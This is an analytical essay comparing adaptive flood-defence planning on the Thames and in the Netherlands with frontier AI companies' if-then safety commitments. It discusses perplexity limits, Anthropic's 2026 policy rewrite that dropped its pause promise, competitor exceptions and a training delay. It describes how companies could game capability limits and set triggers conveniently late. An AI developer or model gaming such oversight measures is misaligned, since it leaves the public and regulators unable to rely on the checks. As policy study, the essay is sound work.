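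The code is thus the only one of the four with a general rule for stopping, and the estimates it requires resemble the dates on a pathway map. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to supervision by the EU's AI Office, so their obligation to respond depends on their own judgement and is weaker than one triggered by a gauge reading.

### Perplexity as a signpost

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

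Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word (or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four would reduce the perplexity to 4.

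Perplexity can be measured very precisely, because a test can include millions of words and chance hardly affects the result. It also needs no expert graders or laboratory. Its accuracy is less certain, because a model that saw the test passages in training will score too well, and companies that split text differently must convert their figures before comparing them. An independent tester could solve much of this by testing models on new text that is kept secret.

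The main problem with perplexity is its relevance. Four days after the proposal, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on a measure.

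Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game perplexity, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Raso and colleagues have no criterion for gaming, since a river does not respond to being measured. In their terms, perplexity would lose relevance once it was used as a limit, because companies would keep it steady while improving their models in ways it does not capture.

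A monitoring system that used only perplexity would be as parsimonious as possible, but incomplete. Perplexity does not distinguish a model that is good at biology from one that is good at hacking, although the two need different safeguards. This would matter less if the only response were a general one, such as slower development, just as a town that will raise its levees in any case does not need to know why the river is rising. Even then, perplexity would have to track general ability, and Kaplan doubts that it does. Perplexity could still serve as an easily measured signal that a model needs closer testing, but it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a company may continue.

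### The missing parts

If-then commitments have monitoring plans. Anthropic has published what it monitors, when it reports, who decides and when outsiders must check. OpenAI and Google have published less, particularly about timing. The plans lack fixed trigger values, which is a weakness, but the Dutch programme had the same weakness in 2018.

None of the three has published a test of whether its signposts would give a warning in time. The Dutch researchers ran such a test with artificial weather records, and AI companies could use their own history. Anthropic could use its biology results for every model since 2023 to work out which test, at which score, would have given enough notice of the need for the safeguards it activated in May 2025. It could also count how many false alarms that score would have caused. With so few models the answer would be rough, but it would show whether any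 of the tests had given useful notice.

Developers also monitor their safeguards less closely than their models. OpenAI's efficacy thresholds are a start, and Anthropic now reports lapses, but a report issued every few months may not reveal that a filter is off until months later.

The largest gap concerns who must act. Someone inside each company has to make a decision, but the outside bodies that now receive information are required to do little with it, apart from the EU's AI Office. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, has no duty under SB 53 to respond when a model crosses a threshold. In the town, the equivalent would be an office that files the gauge readings while the firm that owns the dike decides whether to build a higher one.

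## Revising a commitment

The town's plan assumes that floods will come from the sea. If new dikes upstream began to send much more water down the river, the council would be right to reconsider it. But suppose the council had also promised the farmers behind the dike that work to raise it would start when the gauge reached 30 centimetres, and some had built barns there because of that promise. If the council announced that it was reconsidering the plan just as the gauge reached 29 centimetres, the farmers would suspect that it did not want to pay for the work.

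Supporters of if-then commitments have claimed that people can change them after learning something new, as with an adaptive plan, and can also rely on them even when they become hard to keep, as with a promise. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 brought these two advantages into conflict.

### How an adaptive plan changes

In adaptive policymaking, the approach from 2001 that DAPP builds on, a trigger can start four kinds of response.

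| Response | What it does | In the town | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive action | Protects the plan without changing it | Sandbags on a weak stretch of dike | Blocking a newly found jailbreak |
| Corrective action | Adjusts the plan | A lower trigger, because building takes longer than expected | More frequent tests, because models are improving faster |
| Capitalising action | Uses an opportunity to do better | Raising the dike while roadworks make it cheap | Wider access once the filters are good enough |
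| Reassessment | Reopens the analysis behind the plan | A new plan, because the river is now the main threat | A new policy, because the old one's assumptions have failed |

Defensive, corrective and capitalising actions do not change the plan's objective, and planners can prepare them in advance. Reassessment is needed when the assumptions behind the plan are clearly no longer valid. Nobody can write the replacement plan beforehand, but planners can list the assumptions and monitor them, as the Dutch do with their assumption about the largest flow the Rhine can bring into the country. Outsiders can then see when an assumption has failed.

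Until 2026, Anthropic mostly made small corrections. In a 2024 review, it identified four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and it began to track such gaps. It also relaxed two rules it had failed to meet. It lengthened the interval between tests, and it dropped the sixfold buffer after admitting that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish one. Both changes had sensible reasons, but when a company relaxes rules it has failed to meet, outsiders have less reason to trust its remaining rules.

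In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft of the model to cause this. Security experts can assess that argument, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was about to take effect.

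### Why the two aims conflict

The conflict between plan and promise depends on five premises:

1. A promise to hold a model back restrains a company only if the company keeps it when holding back is expensive.
2. Nobody knows enough to write thresholds and safeguards years ahead that will still make sense when models reach them.
3. The policy therefore has to allow changes.
4. The company that made the promise decides on the changes.
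5. The company learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, which is also when the promise starts to cost money.

If all five are true, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because the promise became expensive to keep. Often both reasons will apply, and the company itself may not know which mattered more.

Anthropic has had to reword its threshold for automated research repeatedly, which supports the second premise. Its record also supports the fifth. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but warned that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later. The company counts it in its favour that it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. Changing it early is more honest than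 waiting until the promise has to be kept, but it is also what one would expect from a company that had just realised it would soon have to keep it.

A company could most easily give up the fourth premise, by letting somebody else approve any change that loosens its duties.

### What version 3.0 changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The commitment remained through several revisions, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last before the rewrite.

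Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended the company's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of competitors, recommendations for the whole industry, goals with target dates, and regular Risk Reports. It also stopped listing the controls that future safety levels would require.

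PC Gamer wrote that the new version had dropped explicit references to "pausing". The word has nearly disappeared, but an appendix still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, which do not all support the same conclusion. It said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could meet the requirements at the higher levels.

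Ambiguity in the thresholds is a reason to write better ones. It hardly explains giving up the promise, because when Anthropic was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed, it applied the safeguards anyway and considered the burden reasonable.

The political climate is a better reason for revision, because an assumption about it failed. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster, encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, create agreement about the risks, and lead to government help by the time the hardest safeguards were needed. By its own assessment, the first two hopes largely came true, but the thresholds created little agreement and governments moved slowly. Dewar would have called these hopes load-bearing assumptions, and a planner would have attached a signpost to each of them in 2023.

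The third reason, that the safeguards may be impossible, justifies changing the commitment only if stopping while others continue would do harm. The promise was to have the safeguards *or* to stop, so a company that can't have them can still keep its promise by stopping, though it would lose a great deal. Anthropic argues in the policy itself that stopping would do harm. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Most of the case for version 3.0 therefore depends on a forecast about competitors.

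Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* suggests pressure from the Pentagon as another influence on the rewrite. Axios had just reported that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had given Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its model without restrictions or face penalties. Anthropic's announcement did not mention this. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the rewrite, which concerned a different subject from Hegseth's demand.

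### The versions since February

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated research; explicit freedom to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel weapons |
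| 3.4 | 8 July | Automated research threshold revised again; fewer staff guaranteed to see the full Risk Reports; public notice of every redaction |

Some of these changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. The trust gained real powers in April. In July, the company stopped guaranteeing the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and lowered the guarantee to at least 200 employees, because it wanted fewer people to have its most sensitive information. Under Version 3.0, the company had relied on all the cleared staff to object if the public reports left out too much.

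In May, the threshold for novel weapons was changed to require less harm but a more capable model. The February version covered models that could significantly help a team make weapons whose harm would be "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The May version covers weapons whose harm would be comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

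The July change to the automated research threshold settled a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The decision fits that purpose, but someone who mainly worries about AI systems doing research that people can no longer follow would want stronger safeguards in that case too.

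None of the four versions restored the old promise. Since version 3.1, the policy has said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it had always been free to pause. Others cannot rely on the new wording, because it says only that Anthropic would consider a pause.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

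Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, wrote a personal defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore his orders while the song lasted.

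According to Karnofsky, Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had always stated in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to keep them.

Version 2.2 supports his main point. A footnote covered the case of another developer passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards. If this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception in the 2023 version was much narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments.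 He is therefore right that the policy always had some exception for competitors, but it was not always as broad as the later footnote.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, objected in two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including the one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the second post, he wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on to make important decisions. Amodei has since given some indirect support for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, but he does not say how many had the promise to pause in mind.

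A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identified the disagreement most exactly. In several years of discussing the policy with Anthropic employees, the commenter had heard at most that the company would revise it as it learned what made a good policy. No employee had said that the commitments held only if every other company made them too. Revising the policy in response to what the company learns is a correction, in the planners' sense. Adding the condition about other companies changes what was promised, and the commenter thought that Anthropic should have included it from the start.

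Before the rewrite, another critic had read the old policy much as Karnofsky does. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, this critic pointed out that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice. The critic complained that the company had presented the policy misleadingly.

So Karnofsky's reading does not completely clear Anthropic. If the old text was an unconditional promise, the company broke it. If the text always had an exception for competitors, the company complied with it but let staff and supporters believe for more than two years that it had promised more. The second fault seems less serious, but it does similar damage to trust in the next promise.

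GovAI was more favourable, crediting Anthropic with being honest about what one company can do, but it worried that other companies would now weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable. A promise that a company no longer intends to keep is worse than no promise, because other people will keep planning around it. But Anthropic had also hoped to start a "race to the top", and competitors can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones.

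### When competitors go ahead

The argument from competition is stronger for some dangers than for others. It is stronger for weapons misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it. If one capable model is already unprotected, a second adds little to the risk.

Sabotage by misaligned AI systems is different because each developer's systems could fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.98², or almost 4 percent, and it falls to 2 percent if one developer stops. A careful company that stopped would therefore substantially reduce the total risk, unless its rival became more dangerous as a result. Yet Anthropic's policy applies the same argument to every kind of danger.

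Exceptions based on competitors' behavior have existed since the first if-then commitments. When METR promoted scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that a developer could go ahead if careless rivals were rushing forward, as long as the developer was open about this, including with governments. Companies have since written exceptions that vary widely in strictness.

| Policy | When the exception applies | What the company must then do |
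|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Show no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
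| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No exception, because the duty to delay applies only in two favourable situations | Explain its reasoning if it relies on the risk from competitors |

OpenAI's clause is the best of these as a promise. It requires confirmation of something that has already happened, and its rule about staying more protective prevents two companies from each citing the other to keep lowering their standards. Google DeepMind left itself almost complete freedom by writing only that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on what others did.

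In the older clauses, a company has a duty unless a competitor behaves badly, whereas under Anthropic's appendix, Anthropic has a duty to delay a highly capable model only in two cases. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and wait until it can do so or has lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match their safety. Under a third provision, it should copy a competitor's better safeguard if this costs no more than it cost the competitor, but this does not necessarily require a delay.

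Neither case covers the most likely situation, in which a single competitor is close behind and its safety is poor or unknown. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Under the 2024 policy, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason for more protection, but under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to wait if it is unsure about its competitors.

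Some protection remains if Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because others would anyway. It must then publish what it knows about other developers' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outsiders can examine this argument, although the company makes the decision.

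### A test for revisions

To tell a planned adaptation from a broken promise, it helps to ask whether the company wrote down the condition for the change beforehand, whether the objective is still the same, who decides, and whether outsiders can check the reason. The answers for version 3.0 depend partly on how one reads the earlier policy.

| Question | If the old promise was unconditional | If it always allowed for competitors |
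|---|---|---|
| Condition written beforehand? | No | Partly |
| Objective unchanged? | No | Arguably |
| Who decides? | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |
| Reason checkable? | Partly | Partly |

Even on the generous reading, Anthropic only partly met the condition it had set for revision. The footnote in version 2.2 described a specific event, and Anthropic did not report that it had happened. Instead, the company used its general power to amend the policy because it expected such an event. The footnote also allowed it only to lower particular requirements while a reckless competitor endangered the world, not to replace the whole structure.

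The two readings differ most over the objective. The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models, while the new one addresses the total risk from AI, which version 3.0 says is what matters to society. Someone who thinks the limit was the promise will see a new objective, while someone who thinks it was always a means of making AI safer overall will see a corrected plan. The second view is reasonable, but it would excuse almost any change, because a company can nearly always argue that the world benefits if it continues to compete.

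Anthropic made the decision itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this consultation does not give the trust a veto. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that its founders and employees can together overrule the trust in any case.

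Outsiders can check some of the reasons given for revising a commitment. They can see whether Congress has passed a law, and they can read RAND's published view of what the strictest security would need. But they can't check whether a pause by one company would have made the world less safe, because that depends on how competitors would have responded.

Anthropic's policy was therefore due for reassessment as a plan, since two of its main assumptions had failed, and the company explained this in public. But the policy failed as a promise. The condition for changing it was at best partly written down, and Anthropic, which stood to save money, made the decision itself.

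A better design would let a company tighten its policy immediately. Before loosening it, the company could require the consent of an independent body and several months' notice, so that staff, customers and governments had time to object or make other arrangements. Anthropic's present rules only require it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. It published version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

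If a rule turned out to be harmful, a notice period would keep the company bound by it for months. That seems acceptable for most of the changes since 2023, none of which Anthropic presented as an emergency. The policy could keep a narrow exception for real emergencies.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay, which no incident had forced, on 30 November. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters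 against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 people to safety work.

Amodei's announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that, at the time of that declaration, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". The appendix does not seem to have required the delay. Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was close, since the day before Amodei's announcement Google DeepMind had attributed its latest model's progress to self-improvement. Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral.

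This is good evidence for Karnofsky's side, because a company without a binding promise accepted what Amodei called a "very substantial" delay in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. It also weakens Anthropic's argument from February, since the company evidently thinks one developer can slow down for six weeks without making the world less safe.

But nobody outside the company could have counted on it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from giving outside evaluators close access. His reading was reasonable but wrong. Anthropic was more cautious than its documents suggested to a careful reader, and it could also turn out to be less cautious. Competitors deciding whether to wait, and governments deciding whether to legislate, need to know what Anthropic will do next time.

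One of the new measures, a waiting period, would be easy to turn into a rule. Constantin reports that when Anthropic has trained a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer. He also hopes to formalise the company's recent steps over time. If the waiting period goes into the policy, the text should specify who may shorten it and on what grounds.

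## Whether adaptive pathways suit frontier AI

AI companies have a reason to copy the water planners only if adaptive plans work in practice. There is not much evidence yet on whether they do, because the oldest have been running for little more than a decade, on problems that will take a century to unfold.

### Moving deadlines on the Thames

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan covers 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close to keep very high tides out of London. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review, explains how the plan changes. Staff track ten indicators, from sea level to public attitudes, and assess them every five years. Every ten years they review the whole plan, and can then switch to another pathway, change their recommendations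 or move a deadline. The dates for the defences can change, but the heights they must reach stay the same.

One indicator has already changed a major deadline. The barrier needs maintenance between closures, so the agency wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average. The walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides, but as the sea rises, the agency has to close the barrier more often to keep tides from coming over them. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes simulations of future closures that allow for sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles and river flow. The results led the agency to move the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

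Sea level alone would have been a poor guide to when the defences needed work. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier. The barrier's more frequent closures, however, suggested that the upstream walls would need work sooner than planned.

No trigger was reached here in the planners' strict sense. The agency acted on a forecast that closures would pass the limit, and so far it has changed a date but has not altered any walls. But the forecast was more useful than the yearly count. The agency has closed the barrier about 221 times since 1982, or roughly five times a year, and 50 of those closures came in 2013–14. A rule based on a single year's count would have prompted action then, even though the average was far below the limit.

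The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists two corrections to lead times. The agency now wants to choose a replacement for the barrier by 2040, ten years earlier than before, to leave time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Experts who knew the estuary well had underestimated this planning time by a factor of two or three, and AI companies have much less experience of building the safeguards they promise.

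The Environment Agency had favoured two options for the Thames Barrier, but it reopened the others when a new analysis showed that the options were closer in costs and benefits than it had thought. Keeping the options open ties up land, however. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency will need rights to land for all seven options until it chooses one, in an estuary where demand for land is very high.

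The agency may still be late with its biggest decision. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that senior officials told the Financial Times in 2026 that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060. The agency has used the gates more than it expected, so the structure has worn faster. Construction could take up to thirty years, the same time the agency left between its planned decision in 2040 and its deadline of 2070. On the officials' dates, the agency should decide by 2030 at the latest, and perhaps should have decided by 2020.

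These are officials' opinions reported by a newspaper, and the published plan still gives 2070. If the officials are right, the agency was late even though it monitored both the closures and the condition of its defences. The surprise came largely from wear in the safeguard, which is also what AI companies monitor least.

The plan has not secured its funding either. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 percent more than the 2012 estimate. Officials now think a new barrier alone could cost at least £20 billion, and the agency is still looking for ways to pay.

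### Dutch and New Zealand experience

Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017) examined the Thames plan and the Dutch Delta Programme in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*. They had worked on these programmes, so they were partly judging their own work, but they also used independent evaluations, interviews and a survey of 645 people at a Dutch water congress.

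They found that pathways worked well for getting a long-term plan approved. The method kept decisions from stalling, made people more aware of uncertainty and helped win political support for keeping options open. Carrying out the plans was harder. Natural variation can hide an approaching tipping point until it is too late, and planners did not yet know how to include measures that prepare for a radically different strategy. Planners also had to keep local authorities, companies and campaign groups committed after the national government replaced a fixed blueprint with a plan that could change.

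The Dutch had set no trigger values by 2018, so none could have fired.

Planners in New Zealand applied adaptive pathways to flood risk on the Hutt River and used simulation games to introduce the method to local governments. This is evidence that councils can learn the method, but it is too early to judge their coastal triggers, because Stephens and colleagues did not expect even the first signals until around 2030.

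### What the reviews can show

Reviewers generally recommend the method. *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, a research review for English flood policy, rates pathways as the most effective tool available for dealing with uncertainty. Haasnoot (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, finds that planners have used pathways widely and are moving from theory to practice. Haasnoot also reports that the plans become complicated when they involve many people, hazards and values, and that governments still have to solve problems of long-term planning and funding. Haasnoot has a stake in the method as the lead author of DAPP, so these admissions are more convincing than the praise.

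None of the reviews can settle whether pathways lead to better decisions than other methods. In their 2013 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues quote the admission by Dewar's team that "nothing done in the short term can 'prove' the efficacy" of a planning method, and answer that planners can learn from theory, practice and simulated cases. These are reasonable sources of evidence, but nobody can observe how London would have fared under a fixed plan instead of an adaptive one.

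AI might provide a quicker test, because models reach new thresholds within months or years and several companies follow different policies at the same time. Researchers could compare how companies with and without prepared fallbacks handle surprises, though the companies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the fallbacks.

### DAPP's conditions of use

DAPP's developers list the conditions under which they think adaptive approaches are particularly useful. The table applies these conditions to the Thames and to frontier AI.

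| Condition | The Thames | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty affects the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Actions take little time compared with the rate of change | Doubtful for a new barrier | Yes for filters, no for the strictest security |
| Solutions are flexible | Yes, while land is available | Yes, until someone publishes or steals the weights |
| People can decide in stages | Yes | Yes |
| Actions stop being good enough within the planning period | Yes | Yes, sometimes within months |
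| Earlier choices limit later ones | Yes | Yes, for a few important choices |
| Decisions have long-lasting effects | Yes | Only some |
| People can detect trends in time | Sea level yes, river flow not yet | Software skills partly, biology poorly |

AI easily meets the first condition. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and a company that expects a dangerous model next year should prepare differently from one that expects it in thirty years.

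Only some AI safeguards meet the condition about speed. Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 running within three weeks. If capability doubles every 131 days, it grows by only about 10 percent in that time, so a company can wait for a warning before improving a filter. The strictest security may take three years to prepare, during which capability would grow more than three-hundredfold. By contrast, thirty years of sea-level rise at the recent rate of 3.6 millimetres a year would add about 11 centimetres on the Thames. Waiting for a trigger therefore makes little sense for the slowest AI safeguards. In DAPP, these would be initial actions, which planners start as soon as they adopt the plan.

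A developer's options stay flexible only until someone publishes or steals the weights. What competitors publish can also remove some of those options, whereas a flood-defence mistake in Rotterdam does not stop London from using its barrier.

Developers can also decide in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. One stage is use inside the company, which usually begins before a model goes on sale.

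Path dependence affects fewer decisions in frontier AI than in river flood defence. A flood barrier lasts for generations, but a developer trains a new model every few months and can change the training data, filters and terms of access each time. The lasting choices are whether to publish model weights, how well to protect them and which secure sites to build. A company would therefore need a much smaller pathways map than London's, focused on those choices.

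The last condition, that people can detect trends, is only partly met. The Environment Agency could see that sea-level rise had sped up, from an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 to 3.6 since 1990. River flows had also increased, but staff could not tell whether this was due to chance. In AI, METR's time horizons show a trend in software work. But Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped distinguishing between its models, and the company recognised only afterwards that its own research had sped up significantly. Even where there is a trend, one new model can jump well ahead of it.

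By these conditions, adaptive pathways suit decisions about filters and access quite well. They help much less with security that takes years to build, or with a danger that nobody can measure, because a company cannot safely wait for a signal in either case.

### The case for adding the missing parts

The AI policies mostly lack prepared alternatives, limits for each safeguard and triggers that allow for lead time. The argument for adding them has five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

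1. Companies will have to change their safeguards repeatedly, at times they cannot predict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

2. Present policies leave companies poorly prepared for such changes. Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's efficacy thresholds cover part of the problem, but neither company has published a set of fallbacks that outsiders could check.

3. The gaps lead to worse decisions. An agreed scale for jailbreaks and a working identity check would probably have made the June withdrawal less disruptive. On the other hand, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and delayed its next training run without a rule that required either, so good managers can sometimes make up for an incomplete policy.

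4. The planners' tools would improve those decisions. The best evidence is the limit on barrier closures, which gave the Environment Agency a reason to bring a deadline forward by fifteen years. But the same plan may have left the agency late in replacing the barrier.

5. Companies would follow the plan when it became expensive. Little evidence supports this, and a planning method developed for public authorities was not designed to ensure it.

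### Competitors and late triggers

A water authority plans for one territory, so London loses no business to a rival city if it raises its flood walls early. An AI company that holds back a model, however, may lose customers within weeks. Mengesha and colleagues argue that competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless there is verification and enforcement. They also say that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a developer's published threshold.

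Control of the Thames flood defences is more divided than this comparison suggests. The agency does not maintain most of the walls upstream of the barrier, and a low stretch of wall can let in water that floods the neighbours too. In the 2023 review, partners asked the agency for clearer roles. Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether the upstream work is feasible, given how many landowners would have to take part. DAPP's developers also admit that planners have paid little attention to cases where people with different goals control different actions. The method therefore has not solved coordination even for flood defences, and competition makes coordination harder for AI.

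But competition weakens some parts of a plan more than others. A company loses little to its rivals by measuring when its filters stop being good enough, or by having an identity check ready. It may even gain. Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans in June if it had been able to check who they were. Rivals benefit mainly when a trigger forces a company to stop or delay, so companies can adopt most of a pathway map on their own but have good reason to avoid those triggers.

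A developer that sets its own trigger also gains by setting it late. It earns money while it waits, and other people would bear most of the damage if it waited too long. Public agencies have reasons to delay as well, because postponing a barrier keeps billions of pounds out of this decade's budget. Yet the Environment Agency brought its own deadline forward. Outside scrutiny may have helped. Experts from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, reviewed the findings on sea level, extreme water levels and river flow, and an advisory group drawn mostly from outside the agency commented on the draft.

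AI companies could copy this by asking outside evaluators to propose a trigger before the test results are known and check it against earlier models. This would make it harder for a company to set the trigger conveniently late, but the company could still ignore it. The law helps somewhat, because a developer in California faces fines if it breaks its published framework. But those fines also give the developer a reason to write a trigger so vague that it can hardly break it.

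### Disagreement about the objective

Haasnoot and colleagues say a pathway map works best when people can sum up their goals in one main objective, such as safety from flooding. They add that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, so nobody can tell whether an action has succeeded. AI policies lack both a single objective and clear targets. People disagree about whether a company should limit the risk from its own models or the total risk from AI, and about how much weight to give to the benefits of open models. The companies use words like "significantly" that can fit several of these views.

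On the Thames, the agency deals with some disagreements by dividing the estuary into 23 areas and letting objectives differ between them. In most areas upstream of the barrier, it plans to reduce flood risk further, while in some outer marshes it accepts that the risk will grow, because major new defences would protect very few properties. Landowners who want more protection may pay for it themselves. This works because a flood on the marshes mostly affects the marshes, but a disease engineered with the help of AI would also reach people who had never accepted the risk.

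Planners can instead work with several targets and compare the results. In the Rhine delta, Haasnoot and colleagues found that the current plan for fresh water might last about fifty years if people accepted a shortage once every ten years, but would need changing sooner if they accepted one only every hundred years. An AI company could draw one map for a strict objective and another for a lenient one, then begin with the steps that appear on both. These would almost certainly include protecting the model weights.

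The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this idea tentative support. Most of the decision rules they tried produced nearly the same ranking of government capabilities, so a government could perhaps start preparing before it had decided how much risk to accept. But agreement on early steps would not settle when to stop a model's development, the question on which the objectives differ most.

### Planning in place of protection

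Engineers who draw maps and maintain indicators have less time to build safeguards. The Environment Agency divides its ten indicators into 27 smaller ones. It published its monitoring findings in February 2021 and the updated plan in April 2023, although it had aimed for 2022. An AI capability that doubled every 131 days would grow about seventyfold between those two dates, so an AI plan that took as long to update would be badly out of date before it was finished.

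An adaptive plan can also make delay look responsible. If an official tells a landowner that the deadline may move, the landowner has less reason to start work. This may be part of the problem with local commitment that Bloemen and colleagues describe. An AI company could likewise respond to every warning with another study and truthfully report that it was following its plan.

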